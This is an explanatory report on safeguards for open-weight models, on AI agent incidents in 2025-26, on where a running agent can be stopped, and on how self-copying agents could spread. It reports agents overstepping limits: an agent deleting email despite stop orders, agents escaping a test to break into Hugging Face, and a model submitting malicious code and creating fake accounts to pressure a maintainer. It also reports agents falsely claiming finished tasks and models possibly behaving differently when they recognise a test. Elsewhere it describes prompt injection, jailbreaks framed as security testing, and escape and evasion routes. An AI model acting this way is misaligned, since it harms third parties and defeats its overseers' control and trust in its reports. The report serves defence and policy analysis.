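Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas. They also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organization, for mentions of safeguards. The table shows how many of the ten developers mentioned a safeguard in each area. A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it.

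| Area | Open problems | Example of an open question | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Does filtering work for skills that attackers and defenders share, such as hacking? | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful text that someone gives it? | 0 of 10 |
| Testing models after modification | 4 | Which changes should testers make to find the worst case? | 1 of 10 |
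| Releasing models in stages | 3 | Can users run part of a model without being able to reconstruct the rest? | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models | 3 | Can a hidden mark in a model survive ordinary changes to it? | 0 of 10 |

Filtering the training data looks most promising. It is the only one of these methods with evidence that it can withstand thousands of steps of further training without doing major damage to the model's other abilities. O'Brien and Casper led both this survey and *Deep Ignorance*, so their judgment isn't independent of the experiment, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also ranks filtering among the most durable defenses.

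Tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a finished model forget a subject or resist relearning it, has done worse. Its developers often report that a model withstood training on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The methods are also hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of nine attacks and applied it to 21 open-weight models.

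Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small part of the model during pretraining, then deletes that part before release. The developer could keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one, much as Anthropic offers Mythos to approved partners and Fable to everyone else.

Staged release could let developers find problems while they can still withdraw the model. Developers might also keep part of the model on their own servers, but constantly exchanging data with the user's machine slows the model down. Encrypting the weights so that nobody can run them without the developer's help works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far too small to be useful here. Tracing could help investigators learn which model someone used, but it wouldn't stop an attack.

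The survey predicts that no solution will be perfect because, with enough data and training, a user can undo any safeguard in a model. A developer can only make that slow and expensive.

### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering training data works best against harm that requires precise, specialized knowledge that appears in few documents, has little to do with the model's everyday uses and is hard for an attacker to find. Parts of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon fit, so filtering could help most with the danger that society is slowest to defend against. Filtering also works on any computer that runs the model. A host or a lab can add its own filters, but an agent on its owner's hardware may have no other lasting protection.

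It helps much less against hacking, where the K3.1 Pro result is the best evidence so far. It probably helps even less against fraud, because a scam requires little beyond the ordinary ability to write convincing messages.

Filtering training data also works less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which removing toxic and other harmful text from the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behavior. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behavior to recognize and avoid it. Rudeness and a willingness to help criminals also require no rare facts, so a model can pick up either from almost any text.

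To reduce the risk of loss of control, developers may do better to add text to the pretraining data than to remove it. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which researchers added many documents about well-behaved AIs during pretraining. A measure of misaligned behavior fell from 45% to 9%, and part of the improvement survived later training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The post suggests that this kind of training may be harder to remove than ordinary safety training. Even if it is just as easy to remove, it could prevent accidents with agents whose owners leave it in place.

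A developer also has to filter out dangerous knowledge before anyone publishes a model that has it. Filtering K3.1 Pro took nothing away from people who already had K3, and filtering the biology out of next year's models will protect the public only from what this year's models can't explain.

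## What harm agents have done so far, and who was running them

Most of the serious harm traced to AI agents so far has come from hacking, which data filtering does little to prevent. Criminals and state-backed groups ran most of those agents, and at least some of the models they used in the largest attacks of autumn 2026 were open-weight. Agents that individuals run for everyday purposes have mostly caused smaller accidents. Labs' own agents have also broken into real systems during tests.

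### Accidents with personal agents

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting large numbers of emails from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She sent it messages ordering it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

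A lab's filters would probably not have helped Yue, whichever of the models OpenClaw supports her agent ran on. People delete their own email all the time, so a lab has no reason to block an agent from doing it for them. Better training might have made the model follow her instruction more reliably. Josh Devon, who commented on the article, argued that an instruction like hers is only a polite request, and that the harness should block forbidden commands itself. An owner can set up such a block with any model.

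The same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh later wrote on his blog that the agent's owner had contacted him anonymously. The owner claimed to have switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. The company whose model wrote the post could still have trained it to refuse, but no company could have followed the whole dispute.

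Outsiders can also turn an agent against its owner. OpenClaw owners download skills from a public registry called ClawHub, and the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly showed in an experiment that an attacker could easily spread a harmful one there. Criminals have used the same route. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report of malicious skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Apple computers. A lab can do little about this, because once the program is on the computer, it can steal data without involving the model.

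Some people got OpenClaw without asking for it. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report sent to the makers of Cline, an AI programming assistant. Cline's makers used Claude to sort these reports and let any GitHub user trigger it. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker then exploited several other weaknesses and put a harmful package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers. Anthropic can train Claude to ignore planted instructions more often, but Cline's makers decided who could send Claude text and what it could do in response.

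### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

These accidents became public because someone noticed and described them. In "Agents of Chaos", the February 2026 experiment with six OpenClaw agents, Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for failures. They put each agent on its own rented virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, and gave it an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. The testers tried to deceive, impersonate and overload the agents.

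Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. They also passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims to one another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when it had not.

In the first case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after some searching it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice, and Ash went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail and never properly checked that the password was gone.

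Ash sensibly kept the password itself secret, recognized that the reset was drastic, and asked for confirmation. But it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account, instead of its owner. The researchers conclude that their agents could carry out limited tasks alone but couldn't reliably recognize when to hand a decision back to the owner.

Ordinary instructions caused trouble too. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They refined the instruction over several days, eventually limiting the agent to unread messages.

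Agents also withstood some attacks. On a timeline of sixteen cases, the researchers marked eight as harmful, four as behavior within the community of agents, and four as defensive. These numbers don't measure how often agents fail, because the researchers needed only one example to show that a weakness existed. They also let untrusted people message the agents, against OpenClaw's advice, so a typical owner's agent would face fewer such attacks.

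Ash ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, but six agents are too few to show whether Kimi or Claude was safer. Neither model's developer could easily have spotted the problem from outside. A request to reset an email account looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a stranger, unless the harness gives the model information about who has authority.

### Spies and criminals on commercial models

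In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. The group got past Claude's trained refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The security engineer Vehent (2026) writes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the campaign ran roughly 80 to 90 percent autonomously. Anthropic eventually caught the group through monitoring and stopped the campaign by banning its accounts, but only after some of the harm was done.

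Vehent lists similar successes, including OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025. In his view, these successes all depended on a control that exists only "while the attacker chooses to be a customer".

Even when attackers are customers of AI companies, the companies have to notice them. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had little technical skill and relied on AI for speed and scale, moving on to easier targets whenever a network was well defended. A single request gave the operator of one service strong evidence of a crime. In it, the attacker provided the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to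 get further in.

Attackers were also already renting open-weight models. In June 2025 Google's researchers found that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, had built malware that queried one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Hugging Face's service during operations against Ukraine. Vehent says it was the first malware anyone had seen query a language model during a real attack. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organizations in Asia.

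### The South Korean bank thefts

The thefts from South Korean banks in autumn 2026 are the best-documented case of one person apparently doing serious damage with agents. The attacker used ARTEX, a free harness that a Chinese developer had released in July for testing a company's security. Like OpenClaw, it works with whatever model the user connects.

Between late September and early October, the attacker stole customer data from several financial companies. Shinhan Bank reported that the theft affected 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. An FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) puts the total at about 67,000. The attacker targeted at least nine banks, and the security company CrowdStrike thought the culprit was most likely a 26-year-old in China, according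 to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Police, however, were still examining whether a person or a group was responsible, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

CrowdStrike could identify the models because the attacker had left folders of files open to the internet. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also used the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI, in Claude Code.

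Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming, and people can connect it to other companies' models, so headlines that blamed Claude for the thefts may have confused the harness with the model. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find groups that trade stolen data on the messaging service Telegram. But Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that some of the Claude Code sessions used GLM and Grok, and that nobody has said which model the others used. If no session used Claude, Anthropic had no requests to filter.

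Vehent concludes that attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines, where they have no account for anyone to close. The bank thefts are a poor example, because CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models. That reseller, or the company supplying it, could have refused the requests. Another finding from Google supports Vehent's point better. Google saw a China-linked group running open-weight models inside its victims' cloud accounts. The group used the victims' computing power, and no AI company served the model.

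ARTEX's developer stopped publishing it on October 8, citing misuse. The withdrawal had little effect because other people had copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that a search of internet data up to November 24 found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Some of these pages belong to legitimate security testers.

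### The rise in attacks since September 2026

State-backed groups began using ARTEX within weeks. On October 21, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used it in an attack through the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organizations. In several cases, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first approaching an organization.

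CrowdStrike found another Chinese group, which it calls Vapor Panda, using ARTEX against more than 200 organizations starting October 17. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defense and semiconductor firms. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed further activity inside nine of the organizations. The headline of Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives a much higher figure of 140 compromised targets in 11 days. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a compromise, and the nine cases are more certain.

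According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike had not identified the second model, so a closed lab may have been serving these attackers too. In one break-in, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly what 2,800 OpenClaw agents might use in a day just going through their checklists. A company serving the model would have good reason to investigate such a customer, unless the customer spread the requests over many accounts or a reseller mixed them with other people's.

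In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI.

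The NCSC was also the most specific about models. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, it attributed the rise largely to freely available attack harnesses combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". API resellers sell access to models, which may be closed or open.

The agency added that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, but their noisy network activity made them easy to detect. Relying on the labs' lead is therefore risky, because if a forgotten password is enough to get in, a model several months behind the frontier can find it. Stronger defenses look more promising, since the fixes already exist.

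Japan's figures also suggest a sharp increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total includes attacks without it. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead many companies to file reports. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that attacks increased than they are of which models the attackers used.

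On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) focuses on ARTEX and similar harnesses. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the American government's current term for all AI. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it also announced no arrests.

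A few days earlier, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such harnesses at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It didn't distinguish between attempts and successful break-ins. According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns that investigators have documented so far. These cases are misuse, and nobody had lost control of the agents.

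### Labs' own agents and official tests

The clearest failures of control happened in security tests of the labs' own models. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during these tests. Martin reported in September that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

In the most serious case, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running both the model and the test, so it could have prevented the break-in with better isolation.

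Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

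AISI then replayed the situation. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make attacks less frequent, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often. They also described the situation as a test more often, so the improvement may be partly a response to being tested.

The labs may encounter dangerous behavior first, but these incidents give little reason to think they can contain it, since an outside company, Hugging Face, had to deal with the results.

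### Who could have prevented the harm

The table sorts the main incidents by who ran the agent and on what model. "Lab" here means the developer of a closed model.

| Incident | Who ran the agent | Model | Reported harm | Could a lab have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted inbox, February 2026 | An individual | Not known | Lost email | Perhaps, through better training |
| Attack on a maintainer, February 2026 | An individual | Models from several companies, by the owner's account | Damage to reputation | In part: the model could have refused to write the post |
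| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Individuals, with add-ons written by criminals | Any | Stolen passwords and other data | No |
| Cline update, early 2026 | A software company, deceived by an attacker | Claude (closed) | Unwanted OpenClaw on thousands of computers | In part, through better training |
| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | A state-backed group | Claude (closed) | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Yes, and Anthropic did stop it, but late |
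| Firewall break-ins, early 2026 | A low-skilled attacker | Several commercial services | More than 600 firewalls | Probably, if the model was closed and its provider had noticed |
| South Korean banks, autumn 2026 | Probably one person | DeepSeek and GLM (open-weight), Grok (closed) | Data on about 67,000 people | Only the part done with Grok |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | A state-backed group | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Nine confirmed break-ins | At most in part |
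| ConnectWise, October 2026 | A state-aligned group | Not known | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 organizations, some successful | Not known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own (closed) | Break-in at an outside company | Yes |
| AISI test, July 2026 | A government institute | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | None found | Yes, together with AISI |

A lab had clear power over the outcome in three of the eleven cases, and two of those were tests in which the lab's own model misbehaved. In the bank thefts and the Vapor Panda campaign, a lab could have closed the attacker's account, but the attacker would still have had DeepSeek. The results might have been worse on some tasks, but nothing suggests that the attackers needed a frontier model.

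None of the eleven is a confirmed case of a model running on its operator's own hardware, where Dickson expects lab measures to fail completely. The lack of such cases may not count against him, because they would also be the hardest to find. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests went through its servers, and investigators learned about DeepSeek's role in the bank thefts because the attacker was careless.

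Suppose that attackers carry out 80 attacks with models served by a company and 20 with models on their own machines. If investigators identify the model in half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will list 40 cases from the first and 2 from the second. Attacks from private machines would then appear to be about 5% of the total, although the true share is 20%.

The public learns only of harms that somebody noticed and had a reason to report. Yue posted about her inbox, and Shambaugh was the target of a public article. Someone cheated by an agent that writes convincing messages may never learn that an AI was involved, and a victim who never detects a spy has nothing to report. But banks that lose customers' data usually have to tell a regulator. The known cases therefore probably include too few frauds and quiet thefts compared with large data breaches.

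Other pressures could make the problem look larger. CrowdStrike and its competitors sell protection against these attacks, and a company that has neglected its security may prefer to blame an advanced AI. People can also mistake other failures for attacks. Skinner notes that technology outages disrupted services across the United States in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

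These incidents can't show the rate of harm per agent, because nobody collects reports from owners who had serious trouble. Only a few accidents with OpenClaw agents became widely known in 2026, and most owners probably had no serious trouble.

None of the eleven incidents is known to have killed anyone, and none involved an agent that spread by copying itself. No account reports damage near the billions of dollars that Scott Alexander expects to trigger a ban on open-weight models. A year of frequent hacking attacks gives some idea of what today's agents can do in that area, but attempts involving biological weapons are so rare that the year gives almost no idea of what agents can do with them.

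## Where a running agent can be stopped

Even an agent running on its owner's hardware depends on other people's services. It needs an internet connection and usually some accounts, and an agent attacking a bank needs access to the bank's systems. An agent that uses a rented model or server also depends on the companies that provide them. Any of these companies that noticed the harm and knew which customer was responsible could interrupt the agent, but only until the owner found a replacement service.

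### The company that runs the model

The lab or hosting company that runs the model has the most complete control, because the agent can't take another step without the model's reply. The company also receives nearly everything the agent reads and writes. But it handles a huge number of sessions and doesn't see their effects on other people. A victim of those effects can't tell which company's model produced them or which customer was using it.

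*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this gap with the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own test. Nobody could attribute the attack to OpenAI's agent until the two investigations connected.

The researchers propose a much faster way to connect such evidence. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal in something the agent will soon read. In a customer support chat, the signal could be an invented reference number. The harness passes the message to the model, so the number ends up in the model company's records. The authority then gives the company the number and a narrow time window, and the company searches its records for the session and the account behind it.

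An owner who expects this can have software reword every message before the model sees it, which would remove the number. To counter this, the researchers put the signal into the meaning of the text, for example in an unusual combination of topic and tone during a phone call. An agent trying to manipulate the person on the line needs both, so removing them also undermines the agent's work. In tests on messaging, web and hacking agents, the simple signals almost always led to the right session when nobody tried to evade them, and the signals based on meaning survived rewording.

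This works for both closed models and rented open-weight ones, but only if the company keeps records and answers the request. Anthropic keeps none for some of its business customers. The authority may also have to ask many companies, since it doesn't know which one serves the agent. Chocron and colleagues leave out models that run on the owner's hardware, where no company has records to search.

Once a company has found the account, it can warn the owner, slow the agent down or close the account. The owner can then move the agent to another model. A dispute over prices in spring 2026 gives some idea of which models owners switch to.

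### When Anthropic restricted outside harnesses

Until April 4, 2026, many OpenClaw owners ran their agents on a flat-rate Claude subscription, which cost as little as $20 a month. Anthropic then stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw and announced that it would do the same for other outside harnesses. People could still use Claude in these programs but had to pay by usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs could rise as much as fiftyfold.

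Anthropic's reasons had little to do with safety. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny, who announced the change, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Agents can run all day, and Anthropic was short of computing power. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* adds that Anthropic designs its own programs to reuse the model's earlier work, which makes them cheaper to serve.

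One person affected was an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who described the switch in *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*. The analyst's agent did programming, reviewed documents and reorganized files, and would have cost $25 to $50 a day at the new prices. The analyst first looked into running a model at home, but the available graphics card had only 24 gigabytes of memory, and a Mac with 256 gigabytes had a waiting time of about five months. The analyst then sent the agent's requests through OpenRouter to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, at about a twentieth of the price, which cut the monthly bill from between $750 and $1,500 to between $38 and $75. The analyst kept the Claude subscription for serious programming.

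Axios found some other users exploring local models. *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced further changes in May, customers replied that they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hugging Face recommended a rented model to anyone who wanted a capable agent back quickly and a local one to people who cared more about privacy.

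Nobody has published a count of where users went. A copy of OpenRouter's ranking for OpenClaw from around early May puts two Chinese models, GLM 5 Turbo and MiniMax M2.7, at the top, which fits the analyst's account. But people were leaving the labs' models on OpenRouter for other reasons too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs handled 23%. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because the first includes closed models from every developer. The labs' traffic on OpenRouter also kept growing in absolute terms, so much of the change came from new use of open models.

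Anthropic soon backed down. In mid-May it offered subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. At the Forrester analyst's rate of use, even the largest credit would have lasted four to eight days. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* reported that Anthropic paused the change on June 15, the day the credits were due to replace ordinary subscription use. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that outside apps still draw on subscription limits, so the April restriction has evidently ended.

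The episode is an obviously flawed test of what a lab's refusal can do, because Anthropic made Claude more expensive but didn't refuse anyone. A person banned for planning a crime would have a stronger reason to leave than someone with a large bill, and couldn't come back by paying more. Still, the analyst moved a working agent to another company's model with little trouble, and the agent was good enough afterward for everyday tasks. The main effect of cutting off an ordinary agent is that the lab can no longer see what it does, though the new host can monitor it if it chooses to.

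OpenRouter has become another chokepoint. An owner needs only one access key to use any model it lists, and it points OpenClaw users to some free ones. If OpenRouter closed an account, the owner would lose access to hundreds of models at once, but could still get the same models by signing up directly with their hosts.

### Harness developers and default settings

OpenClaw's developers can't switch off an agent on someone else's machine, and withdrawing the code would probably achieve as little as it did with ARTEX. ClawHub, the add-on registry, can remove malicious skills, but owners can install skills from elsewhere.

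Because developers choose the default settings, they have more influence over owners who mean no harm. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined how OpenClaw users talk about risk. The users worried mostly about what the agent could access, such as files, passwords and networks, and they decided this when they installed it, not during a task. One user put OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server to keep it away from personal files. An owner who accepts the defaults at installation may therefore keep them for months.

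The foundation had a good opportunity to change them in the summer of 2026. On August 30 it released OpenClaw 2.0, which took nearly seven weeks and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted (Rudolph, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, 2026). The new version is much easier to set up. It looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer (ifeng, *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果*, 2026).

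Security improved less. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the release includes a sandbox for running untrusted code but leaves it off by default. The release also adds a store for passwords and keys but doesn't encrypt them on disk, so anyone who gets into the machine can probably read them.

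A simpler installer brings in beginners, who are the least likely to look for a sandbox and turn it on. Turning the sandbox on by default would limit accidents and the damage from malicious skills, whichever model the agent used. It would not stop an owner who wants the agent to attack someone, because that owner can turn it off.

### Cloud companies, payment services and websites

If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud company can shut that server down without understanding what the agent is doing. The company can see how much computing the server uses and which addresses it contacts, but an agent that exchanges small amounts of text with a model looks much like any other web service. The company will therefore usually act only after a complaint. After a shutdown, the owner can restart the agent on a laptop or another cloud company's server if they have a copy of its text files.

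Cloud companies matter most where a few of them host many agents. Three Chinese companies hosted about half of the exposed installations that CyberDesserts counted in March, so the Chinese government could have reached those agents with three orders. It chose the narrower rule on office devices instead. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce because employers control the computers in their offices, but it doesn't cover employees' computers at home.

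Payment services can stop an agent from buying things, including its own servers and model access. They see the amount and the recipient, and banks must know who their customers are, so they can help find an agent's owner even when they can't tell that an agent made the purchase. But an agent on its owner's hardware may never need to buy anything, and cryptocurrency lets some owners avoid banks.

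The operator of a website or email service can see only what an agent does on that service, and may not realize it is an agent if it logs in with its owner's password. The operator can close the account if the agent misbehaves, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent can then move to another service. In its example, an agent malfunctions without its owner's knowledge and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site blocks the agent separately, after the damage to that site has begun.

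When an agent attacks a bank or a hospital, blocking it is ordinary computer security. This is the only measure that works equally well against all three ways of running an agent, but it protects only the organization that uses it.

### Identifying agents and their owners

Blocking would work better if services could recognize an agent that had caused trouble elsewhere, and if someone could trace it to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for this, comparing them to the traffic lights and license plates a city needs in addition to driving lessons.

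Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which works like a license plate by linking an agent or its actions to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. An agent ID would carry further information, such as certificates about which tools the agent may use. They also suggest separate website entrances for agents, which would keep their traffic apart from people's, and rollbacks, which would let a service undo an agent's actions.

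Rollbacks are useful as soon as one company adopts them. Yue, for example, could have used one to recover her inbox. Agent IDs, by contrast, help only if many services recognize them, and no service has much reason to be first. Owners can also remove labels from what an agent sends, just as people strip hidden watermarks from pictures.

The larger problem is that criminals won't register their agents. IDs would restrain them only if services turned away agents without one, and it is hard to tell an unregistered agent from a person using a browser without asking people to prove who they are. IDs are much more promising for the owner in *IDs for AI Systems*, who runs several agents in the background and rarely checks them. If an agent malfunctioned, services could report the problem under its ID, and other services could refuse the agent until the owner had fixed it. This would work even for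 a model run at home, because the ID is attached to the agent's interactions with the outside world and doesn't depend on who runs the model.

Identification also matters because an agent has no legal standing, so a court needs a person or a company to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues note that several parties might share the responsibility, such as an employee who used an agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employed them. It is less clear how responsible an individual is for something their agent did unasked. In "Agents of Chaos", for example, the agent Ash proposed resetting its email account and did so after a stranger approved.

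A court order can reach an agent on private hardware as easily as one that runs on Claude, and almost nothing else in the chain can. But court orders are slow. Chocron and colleagues think existing methods of investigation are good enough for single incidents but can't keep up with many, because investigators have to gather records from several organizations each time. An owner can also stay anonymous, as the one behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh did.

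### An agent that copies itself

Suppose an agent has copied itself to a server that nobody supervises and the copy keeps working, so there is no owner to find.

An agent like OpenClaw's could escape human control more easily by copying itself than by stealing its model's weights, the route that people worried about escape have usually imagined. The files that define the agent, including its personality, memories and standing tasks, take up about 50 kilobytes, and the harness is free to download. The model doesn't need to be copied, because the new agent can send its requests to the same company as the original did.

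The time needed to move a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. An uncompressed model with 500 billion parameters is roughly a terabyte.

| What has to move | Size | At 10 megabits per second (slow home connection) | At 10 gigabits per second (fast data center link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and memory files | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds | Far less than a thousandth of a second |
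| Weights of a large model | 1 TB | About 9 days | About 13 minutes |

The weights are 20 million times as large. Their size protects them on a home connection, where a transfer would take nine days and could easily fail or attract attention. Between data centers, size offers little protection, and the greater obstacle is that running the stolen model takes many expensive chips. An agent that uses an open-weight model can avoid both problems by renting the model from a host that already has it.

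Copying an agent's files is trivial, but keeping the copy running is harder. The copy needs a computer, access to a model and a way to pay for both, and it has to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills involved, including buying computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. The tests cover both models that copy their own weights and agents that can replicate without doing so.

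The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These two did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where the tasks are harder and someone may be watching. It had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

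Those are the latest published scores, and they are old. If the length of task that models can handle has doubled every 3.6 to 5.5 months since then, models can now handle tasks 7 to 18 times as long. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so they have probably passed the summer 2025 level too. That matters because someone could remove an open-weight model's refusals and tell the agent to spread, which seems a more likely start than an agent spreading without being told to.

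An agent that has to complete several stages to copy itself can fail often even if it usually succeeds at each one. If it succeeds at each of four independent stages 60% of the time, it gets through all four in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of its attempts, so it would need about eight attempts on average to make one new copy. The number of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. Companies could therefore end an outbreak without finding every copy, as long as they removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

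Stopping agents could become harder over time. An agent can edit its own files, so copies would differ, and the versions that spread best would become the most common. Computer viruses also have variants, but an agent, unlike a virus, can reason about why its last attempt failed. But many edits would make an agent worse at surviving, and a line of copies that earned no money would stop running when its credit ran out.

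The damage would probably resemble that of computer viruses: scams, spam, phishing and stolen computing power. Such an agent is no more capable than the model it rents, so it is a far smaller danger than a frontier model that has escaped with its weights. But it could arrive much sooner, because it takes less skill.

Computer viruses can take a long time to clean up. In 2021, authorities in eight countries worked together to seize the servers of Emotet, a program that had infected computers around the world, and made arrests. Within a year Emotet, which had people behind it who could rebuild it, was spreading again. Agents that copied themselves would not need people to rebuild them, as long as one copy survived somewhere with access to a model.

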